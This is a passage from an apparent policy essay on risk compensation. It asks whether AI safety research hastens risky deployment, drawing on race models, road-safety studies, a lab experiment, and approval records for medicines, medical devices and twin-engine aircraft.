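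A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's utility by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states. A state may therefore deploy before it has mastered the technology, partly to win and partly to stop its rival from deploying something even more dangerous.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard starts at level 1. The weaker version available at level 2 has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it. The table shows what happens as safety research makes the most powerful versions less dangerous. They report changes in behaviour of about 20 and 17 per cent. The last column comes from solving their equations with the same settings.

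| Danger of each attempt with the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version at once; if the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful | 10% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 6% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 6% |

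In Stafford and colleagues' model, cutting the technology's danger from 22 to 16 per cent brings the first deployment forward and makes a disaster about four times as likely. Even at 6 per cent, the race is riskier than it was at 22 per cent. These are favourable results, because where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues choose the one with the least risk.

The sudden jumps come partly from the small number of options. A real government can deploy slightly more or slightly sooner, so its response would probably be more gradual. But safety work can also backfire in the one-developer model, which allows any level of capability, so the small number of options cannot fully explain the backfiring.

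Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. Higher enmity makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals would use their most powerful weapons anyway. Enmity also changes how a lead affects risk. A moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up, but a very hostile one with a reasonable chance of winning gambles on technology it barely understands. If the very hostile laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with less danger, so the overall risk falls.

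Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large reduction in danger, or work on a less powerful version of the technology that states could use instead. The second suggestion matches the advice from the one-developer model and does not require keeping any safety method secret.

The risk in a race also depends on what rivals know about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large advantage. Jensen and colleagues report that an earlier version of the paper found that making each side's capabilities public reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A published evaluation could therefore affect the pace of a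 race by informing competitors as well as the developer's own managers.

### The danger of holding a model and the danger of training the next

These models treat a launch as a gamble whose odds depend on what the developer deploys. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a time dimension by modeling a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

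He separates two dangers. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, so it builds up month by month and depends on how capable the model is. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before, so it builds up with each gain in capability. At any moment the total is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × exp(−safety knowledge).

Safety knowledge grows as researchers work. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts both dangers to about 36 per cent of what they would otherwise be.

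Waiting would always help if all the danger came from training stronger models, because the developer would eventually take the same steps with more knowledge at each one. If all the danger came instead from holding a model, and were the same at every level of capability, waiting would only prolong the exposure. When that danger grows with capability, delay can still help, because researchers learn more before they face the greatest danger.

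Suppose that training the next model today would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a year of safety research would reduce this to 3.6 per cent. The company keeps using its present model during that year. If the present model's risk starts at 1 per cent a month and falls as safety knowledge grows, it adds up to about 7.5 per cent over the year. Leaving aside the danger of using the new model, the total risk of waiting is then about 11 per cent, slightly worse than training now. If the present model's risk starts at half a per cent a month, the total is about 7 per cent and waiting is better. A pause in training therefore does more good if the company also restricts its present model.

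### How safety research changes the speed of the race

Gan then models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 per cent into safety. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that maximised their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. That rule would nearly halt research on capability, cutting it to 0.06 per cent of computing power. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

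The companies race because each one counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because a month's delay helps its rivals win the prize. In the main scenario, a racing company accepts a month's delay only in return for 33 times the reduction in danger that the common rule requires.

The next table shows what happens if safety research becomes more or less productive. The third and fourth columns are Gan's results, and the lengths come from his formula for arrival dates.

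| Productivity of safety research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe with research at 50% | Chance of catastrophe after companies adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 14.6 months | 86% | 89% |
| Main scenario | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 16.9 months | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 15.6 months | 51% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 14.6 months | 32% | 44% |

Better safety research brings the most powerful AI forward by one to three and a half months. Companies cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the improvement in safety by racing faster, but safety still improves overall. An earlier date therefore does not by itself show that safety work has done harm.

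Worse safety research also speeds up the race. A company slows down because the time lets researchers try to make the next model safer. If they learn little from a month's delay, the company has little reason to accept it. Wei Dai's argument requires unsolved problems to make companies wait, so it assumes that companies expect waiting to solve those problems.

But safety knowledge in this model reduces every danger by the same proportion, so the model leaves out Dai's central concern. If some problems remained illegible and researchers needed calendar time to understand them, losing three months would matter more than the table indicates. Researchers could test his argument directly with a model that has two kinds of safety knowledge, only one of which company leaders could recognise.

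In Gan's model, if only one of the three companies slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. He expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in the model each company gains as much from going faster as before.

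### What nobody has measured

Gan's figure of 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he presents the whole scenario as an illustration. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, racing is still more dangerous than the common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. He also assumes that the two dangers are equal at full speed. If holding models accounted for more than about 79 per cent of the danger, or if the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition in his model would make companies race at the speed he assumes.

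The strength of the race is also an assumption. In Gan's main scenario, arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. He chose this figure to make the companies race at the assumed speed. Sales and investment after past launches could provide an independent estimate, although today's chatbot market may be a poor guide to the market for AI that surpasses human scientists.

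Applying Jensen's model would require finding out how the cost of safety grows with performance. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that scores on safety tests improve predictably with computing power, but a better score does not amount to a known reduction in the chance of disaster.

To apply the one-developer model, a researcher would need to know what a company would have deployed if safety had been no concern. Launch plans from before a safety delay could give a rough idea. Comparing the company's own risk estimates with an independent assessor's would help show how much of its behaviour comes from false confidence. Neither method would show how much the company values life without the system. One reader of the essay thought AI developers and safety researchers differ more in how dangerous they think AI is than in what they want from it. If so, credible evidence could bring their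 decisions closer together.

All these models also assume that developers weigh safety against usefulness in a consistent way. This assumption suits a reasonable developer in a hurry, but Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that in other situations, the usefulness lost to a precaution is only one predictor of whether it is politically feasible. For example, a board that fears a scandal may refuse a small risk and accept a larger one that nobody is talking about.

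Finally, nobody knows how long developers take to respond. *Notes on risk compensation* warns that a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a safety method has learned little about its eventual effect. To measure that effect, someone would have to track both the risk and developers' behaviour long enough to see whether the first improvement lasts.

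## Experiments and accident statistics on risk-taking after safety improvements

Most of the evidence on how much of a safety gain people take back as extra risk comes from roads. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, uses airbags as an example. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and that airbags cut the risk of injury by 25 per cent for any given number and severity of accidents. Deaths would fall to 750 if everyone drove as before, but would fall less if drivers compensated by taking more risks. The table shows what this compensation would look like.

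| Deaths a year with airbags | Share of the gain taken back | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0% | None |
| 850 | 40% | Partial |
| 1,000 | 100% | Full |
| 1,100 | 140% | More than full |

Researchers can count the deaths that happen, but they have to estimate the 750. Most of their disagreements are about that estimate.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, and steering columns and windscreens that do less damage in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman examined these rules in a 1975 study, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. He related national trends in road deaths to economic and other conditions, and found no fall in deaths that he could credit to the rules. His most confident result, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*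 (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He thought that drivers have a demand for risk, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars had fully offset the benefit to people inside them.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several researchers who found that seat belts and the new car designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. This alone doesn't refute Peltzman, because deaths among people outside cars could have risen at the same time.

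Later researchers got different answers from similar data. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but much less than the engineering benefit. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a large effect but could not estimate it precisely.

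National figures are weak evidence for any of these answers because they provide few observations and many other things that affect road deaths change over the same years. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests of car safety policies have found some compensation but used aggregate data. Such data cannot show whether the people who drove more dangerously were the ones with the safer cars.

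### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, made this comparison for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. A seat belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die.

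People buckle up partly because the roads are dangerous, so deaths can be higher where more people wear belts even if belts don't make drivers less careful. The data at first showed this pattern for deaths both inside and outside cars, which seemed to indicate more than full compensation. Some earlier researchers had accepted similar results as evidence for Peltzman's theory. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and a weaker law raised it by about 11.

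With these corrections, a 10 per cent rise in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 1.3 per cent and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. The margins of error do not rule out partial compensation. At their upper end, extra deaths outside cars would offset about a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of the analysis and two-fifths in another.

The method's main weakness is that deaths outside cars vary a lot for reasons the data do not capture, such as how much people walk and cycle. It could also miss careless driving that harms only people in cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. Riskier driving might explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that careful drivers tend to buckle up first, and belts save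 fewer lives among people who rarely crash.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent, and the main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states replaced a weaker law with a stricter one.

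*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that drivers might take years to notice that they are safer and change how they drive. Anderson and colleagues found little sign of such a delayed change. Four or more years after a stricter law took effect, deaths inside cars were still lower and deaths outside them had not risen.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. A driver can use them to go faster or brake later, so anti-lock brakes are a better test of risk compensation than seat belts.

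Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. The cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others, although in different kinds of accident. If the brakes would have prevented crashes had drivers not changed their behaviour, the drivers compensated fully. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which reports the trial, lists six ways they compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in some conditions.

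The trial has two main weaknesses. Equal crash rates could mean either that drivers compensated by taking more risks or that the brakes prevent few crashes in city traffic. The researchers collected the accident data in 1981–83 but the behaviour data in 1985–86, so they could not link particular habits to particular crashes.

American accident records were similarly puzzling. With anti-lock brakes, fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 per cent, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28 per cent. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, checked whether faster driving explained the increase. They measured the speed of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways and recorded almost 10,000 number plates to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly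 faster at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Mazzae and colleagues measured only speed, on divided highways in daylight, so their data can't support their conclusion that drivers do not compensate for anti-lock brakes in everyday driving. A speed gun can't detect the inattention that the Munich researchers reported.

Compensation may also depend on how well drivers know their car's safety features. Mazzae and colleagues describe an earlier test-track experiment with 80 people, in which those who had practised emergency stops with anti-lock brakes drove faster, while those who had only heard the benefits explained did not drive significantly faster. Most drivers on public roads had less preparation than either group. In a national telephone survey, 18 per cent of respondents did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes.

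### Racing drivers

Racing drivers know their cars well, and a little more speed can win them a race. *Notes on risk compensation* describes the evidence from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as apparently especially strong. It cites studies by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and by Pope and Tollison (2010), but does not say how much of the safety gain drivers offset by taking more risk, so it does not show whether compensation was partial or full.

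*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* has a clearer result for Formula One. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means that drivers fully offset them by taking more risks. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. The main weakness is that Formula One drivers chose a very dangerous job and are so few that a handful of bad crashes could noticeably change the estimate.

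The better-controlled studies of ordinary drivers suggest little or partial compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* also judges that it is usually partial, because most measured safety improvements do some good. But it warns against concluding that compensation never happens, since drivers would obviously take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. Full compensation has some support from Munich and Formula One. Seat-belt data seemed to show more than full compensation, but no longer did once Cohen and Einav corrected for the danger of the roads.

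### A laboratory race between two companies

Unlike most drivers, AI companies are racing each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

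The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who chose unsafe development half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

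The table shows the results for the 338 people in the main analysis. The last two columns follow from the rules of the game.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices | Average earnings if both always choose safe | Average earnings if both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 136 | 56% | £1.18 | £0.14 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | £1.18 | £1.22 |

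Lowering the maximum risk has the same effect as a safety improvement, because each unsafe choice becomes less dangerous. When the maximum was 60 per cent instead of 90, players would have had to choose unsafe development about 85 per cent of the time to face the same risk as at 90 per cent. They chose it 56 per cent of the time in both versions, so they did not compensate for the lower risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had committed to this comparison in advance and expected players to be more careful at 90 per cent.

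Players chose unsafe development more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but a winner who behaved like the average player still faced a risk of only about 6 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the most dangerous version. Riskier choices could not have fully offset the lower maximum, because somebody who always chose unsafe development would face a risk of only 10 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han also added this version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the 60 and 90 per cent versions. The difference in behaviour may therefore have other causes.

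A rival's behaviour was a better predictor of players' choices. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development had about a 65 per cent chance if a rival had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one step behind raised a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 per cent. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first choices. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn that neither establishes cause and effect.

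### From drivers to AI companies

AI companies probably compensate more than ordinary drivers do. A company knows about its own safeguards, whereas many drivers did not understand their brakes. Seat-belt laws applied to people who had no plans to drive differently, but a company may build a safeguard specifically so that it can release a model, as OpenAI did with Astra. A driver gains only a few minutes by speeding, but a company, like a racing driver, may gain much more from taking risks. The one-developer model in the previous section predicts more compensation when the gain is larger.

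Drivers also bear much of the risk they take, whereas most of the damage from an AI failure may fall on people outside the company. It therefore matters whom a safeguard protects. A filter that stops a chatbot from embarrassing its maker mainly protects the maker, much as a seat belt protects the driver. If the company responds by releasing the chatbot more widely, other people face more risk and get little protection from the filter. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon protects strangers directly, as better brakes do. Researchers who study AI companies should therefore count harm to outsiders separately, as Cohen and Einav did.

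Drivers and AI companies also differ in how quickly they learn that a safety measure has failed. Mazzae and colleagues describe tests in which anti-lock brakes lengthened stopping distances on loose gravel by about 27 per cent. A driver who doesn't know this may find out the first time the car slides. An AI company quickly learns about faults that annoy its customers every day, but if a safeguard fails only against a skilled attacker, the company may see months of good results and keep taking risks that it would avoid if it knew about the weakness.

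The laboratory race raises a possibility that road studies mostly miss. If companies copy each other, as the players seemed to, one company might release sooner because of a safety improvement, and its rivals might then rush their own releases without having made that improvement. However, the players could not harm anyone outside the game and had no regulators or reputations to worry about.

Researchers cannot use accident statistics to measure how much AI companies compensate for safeguards by taking more risk, at least for disasters that are rare or have never happened. They could instead observe the companies' behaviour, as Mazzae and colleagues observed cars from bridges, and record how soon a company releases a model after adding a safeguard, how many people get access and which older precautions it drops. But these records would miss a company that kept to its release schedule and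 checked its models less carefully.

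## What approval records for medicines, devices and aircraft show about speed

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and aircraft record when they approve a new product, and often what goes wrong with it afterwards. These records help show whether requiring more evidence delays release, and whether faster approval makes products more dangerous.

### The 1962 law on proof that drugs work

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 180 days that the evidence did not adequately show it was safe. The 1962 drug amendments also required proof that the drug did what the company claimed, gave the FDA control over clinical tests and removed the 180-day limit. Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old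 law.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new drugs that contained a chemical nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, he related the yearly numbers up to 1962 to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. His equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

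He had only 15 years of data for that equation, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation explains the earlier fall by market conditions, but it could still predict the following eight years poorly. Thalidomide might also have made companies more cautious even without a new law.

British figures provide a partial check, because a worldwide shortage of good ideas should have affected Britain too. American patients got 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the law's effect, since companies that sold in both countries would sometimes abandon a drug altogether when the American tests cost too much.

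Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from going without effective new drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. This figure does not include any injuries that the extra testing prevented, because he left the law's effect on safety to a separate study.

The number of new drugs fell after the law, and Peltzman found no strong evidence that each one still introduced sold better than earlier new drugs had. He had also considered that the law could increase the number. If doctors had distrusted companies' claims, FDA approval might have raised demand for new drugs by enough to cover the cost of the tests, and companies would have developed more of them.

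### Review deadlines

Congress removed the FDA's time limit in 1962, but critics later complained that the agency was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, on condition that it finished nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatment, and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

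Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed this. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the subject again with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012).

The deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. Among priority drugs still under review, the rate of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. Among 337 drugs from after 1992, the odds of a new boxed warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a withdrawal for safety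 reasons were 6.9 times as high.

The second figure must be based on very few drugs. *How safe are new drugs*, a study of Canadian withdrawals, cites an American count in which 2.9 per cent of new drugs left the market. At that rate, about ten of 337 drugs would be withdrawn.

A drug with awkward evidence might also take until the deadline to review and cause more problems later, whether or not anyone rushed. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. They also got similar results when they compared drugs approved just before a deadline with pre-1992 drugs whose reviews took equally long. That comparison is not conclusive, because drugs approved that quickly without a deadline were probably the easier cases. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, so the size of the effect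 remains uncertain.

The effect, if it is real, comes from hurrying to meet a deadline, and a review can be short for other reasons. Extra reviewers can save time without skipping any work, for example, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the rush mainly harms the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, some of these drugs deserved approval but needed better warnings. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm if patients gain enough from earlier treatment.

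### Approval before the final evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases. The company may sell the drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run a trial to confirm that patients are better off.

A drug may help patients even if trials have not confirmed its benefit, because a trial can be too small or too slow to detect it. Judging the policy as a whole requires counting both the patients who took drugs that did not help them and those who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

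*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a finding that drugs from accelerated pathways are 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning after approval. But many of these drugs treat deadly diseases, for which doctors and patients accept harsher side effects, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of speed.

Withdrawing an approval can take much longer than granting it. The FDA gave Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

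### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Comparing two regulators that judge the same products avoids some of these difficulties. To sell a high-risk device in the United States, a company must generally show the FDA that the device is safe and effective, often with a large randomised trial. In the European Union, a company could choose among private organisations called notified bodies, which checked safety and performance but usually accepted smaller and cheaper trials.

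Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the two systems using data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale at one time, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before they went on sale | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
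| Total length of those trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets went on sale in the United States an average of 10 months later. The extra trial time came mainly from recruiting more patients, which suggests the demand for evidence caused much of the delay.

Other devices fit this explanation. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* covers heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. The typical gap was one month where the FDA only asked whether a device was substantially equivalent to an existing one, and 36 months where it required its strictest review. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found gaps of three to seven years for ten heart and blood-vessel treatments. Companies may also have chosen to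 apply later in the United States, so the FDA's requirements may not explain the whole gap.

### Whether Europe's faster approvals cost safety

The figures in TCTMD's article come from *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (2016), for which Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues searched public records for safety alerts and recalls affecting 309 devices. Alerts or recalls affected 27 per cent of the devices approved first in Europe and 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for device type, approval route, company size and other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 6.2.

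One difficulty is that companies choose where to launch, and may take a device with weak evidence to Europe because they expect the FDA to refuse it. Of the 232 devices in the Europe-first group, 103 had no American approval. Hwang and colleagues adjusted their figure for this, but could not adjust for everything a company knew about its own device.

Recalls also depend on how dangerous a type of device is. In the United States, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* that devices from the stricter review route had 2.7 times the recall rate of those from the easier one. The FDA sends the riskiest devices down the stricter route, so this difference does not show that strict review makes devices fail. Similar differences between devices could distort a comparison of countries, although Hwang and colleagues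 compared devices within broad medical fields.

Public records may also miss many failures. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, describes a British study in which researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the clinical data behind the approval. Only four makers supplied them.

The Boston Consulting Group reached a different conclusion from Hwang and colleagues, finding no difference in recalls among devices sold in both Europe and the United States, according to Grennan and Town. But that comparison leaves out the devices that never reached the American market, and strict review would have had its largest effect on those. The FDA replied with a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would not have met its standard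 for effectiveness. The FDA picked those cases itself, so they show that strict review can prevent harm but not how often it does.

### When better evidence speeds up use

Most patients get a product some time after it is approved. Grennan and Town found that European doctors used a stent more, and more consistently, while it was in American trials. Their use of stents that were not in such trials showed neither change. The two groups of stents had been about equally unpredictable when they first went on sale, so Grennan and Town concluded that the difference came from what doctors learned from the trials.

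In an average month, 49 per cent of the stents that European doctors implanted were not yet on sale in the United States, and 23 per cent never would be. Thomas Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors "essentially" do not use devices approved before a clinical trial, but that is too strong for stents.

Faster uptake can still make up for a later start. Suppose doctors would either use a poorly tested stent in 100 patients a month now, or wait ten months for a better trial and then use it in 150 patients a month. Thirty months from now, 3,000 patients would have received the stent under either policy. After that, the better-tested stent would have reached more patients, which is a benefit if the stent is good. If it has a fault that the trial missed, the trial could increase the number of people harmed, because doctors would trust the stent more.

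Grennan and Town built a model to weigh earlier access against the risk of choosing a poor stent. They estimated that the benefits were greatest when trials lasted at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, a length they could not distinguish statistically from American policy. European patients also benefited from trials that the FDA had demanded. Without the information from those trials, the total value of the European stent market to patients and companies would have been about 6 per cent lower. Both systems required basic safety checks, so these estimates concern evidence of effectiveness. They also leave out any research that companies abandoned because trials were expensive.

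### How twin-engine airliners won longer routes

Aviation regulators have relaxed limits in stages as evidence accumulated. From 1953, American rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. Piston engines failed often enough to justify this. Jet engines were much more reliable, but the rule still forced twin-engine jets to take indirect routes across oceans or kept them from crossing at all.

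In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published conditions for flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it added conditions for 180 minutes. The usual process had five steps:

1. The manufacturer counted how often that type of engine had shut down in flight, across all the airlines that used it. For 120 minutes, the FAA looked for a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or one every 20,000 hours.
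2. The manufacturer corrected the causes of shutdowns and showed that other essential systems, such as electrical power and cargo fire protection, would last through a long diversion.
3. The airline showed, usually with a year's experience of the same aircraft and engine, that it could maintain and operate them reliably.
4. After a year of flights under the 120-minute limit, the airline could apply for 180 minutes. By then the shutdown rate for that engine type had to be about 0.02 per 1,000 hours.
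5. The airline and manufacturer went on reporting failures, and the FAA could shorten the limit if reliability got worse.

The lower shutdown rate more than offsets the longer diversion. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine stops during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 0.02, the chance during a three-hour diversion is about 0.6 in 10,000, and the first engine is also less likely to stop.

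This calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, but bad fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who made the same mistake on each. To reduce the risk from maintenance mistakes, the FAA told airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

Regulators have disagreed about whether tests can replace a record of ordinary flights. When the twin-engine Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, the FAA allowed it to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, relying on an unusually demanding test programme and experience with earlier aircraft. European regulators limited it to 120 minutes at first and wanted a year of operation before raising the limit. Regulators have since allowed some twin-engine aircraft to fly more than five hours from an airport.

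Credible evidence clearly widened use here. It is less clear how much the rules themselves improved safety, because engines were improving anyway. But the rules gave airlines that wanted shorter ocean routes a strong reason to find out why their engines shut down.

### What makes an early permission reversible

The FAA could reverse these permissions because each one applied to future flights. In 2018 it cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from as much as 330 minutes to 140, after engineers found that blades in their Rolls-Royce engines could crack. If one engine failed, a long flight at high power might have made the other fail too. Airlines could keep flying the aircraft on routes closer to airports while Rolls-Royce worked on a repair.

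The FAA also usually got its warnings without a crash. When one engine stops, the aircraft can normally land safely on the other, and the failure still counts in the record. Regulators could withdraw permission for the Boeing 737 MAX to fly just as quickly, but they did so only after two crashes.

Medicines meet these conditions only in part. A patient can stop taking a drug, but the injury may be permanent and the warning may come late. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study in which half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction. Makena shows that a drug may stay approved for some time even after clear evidence against it.

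Implanted devices are harder still to withdraw. A regulator can stop new sales at once, but a surgeon may have to operate again to remove a device already in a patient. *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* points out that trials often follow patients only briefly, although problems with a permanent implant may take years to appear. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it more easily, much as an airline can ground its planes. If the company has published the model's files, withdrawal is harder, as it is with an implant.

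The benefit of early approval also depends on collecting evidence afterwards. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from everyday use, because nobody systematically linked each type of stent to patients' outcomes. In the study's most favourable case, where such records were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, earlier approval combined with better records would have raised the total benefit by 15 to 18 per cent.

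## How assessors judge a safety case

Requiring more evidence often delays approval. Whether the delay makes a product safer depends partly on how well someone judges the evidence. In industries that use safety cases, an assessor does this by checking whether the argument holds and looking for dangers the developer missed.

### From hazards to evidence

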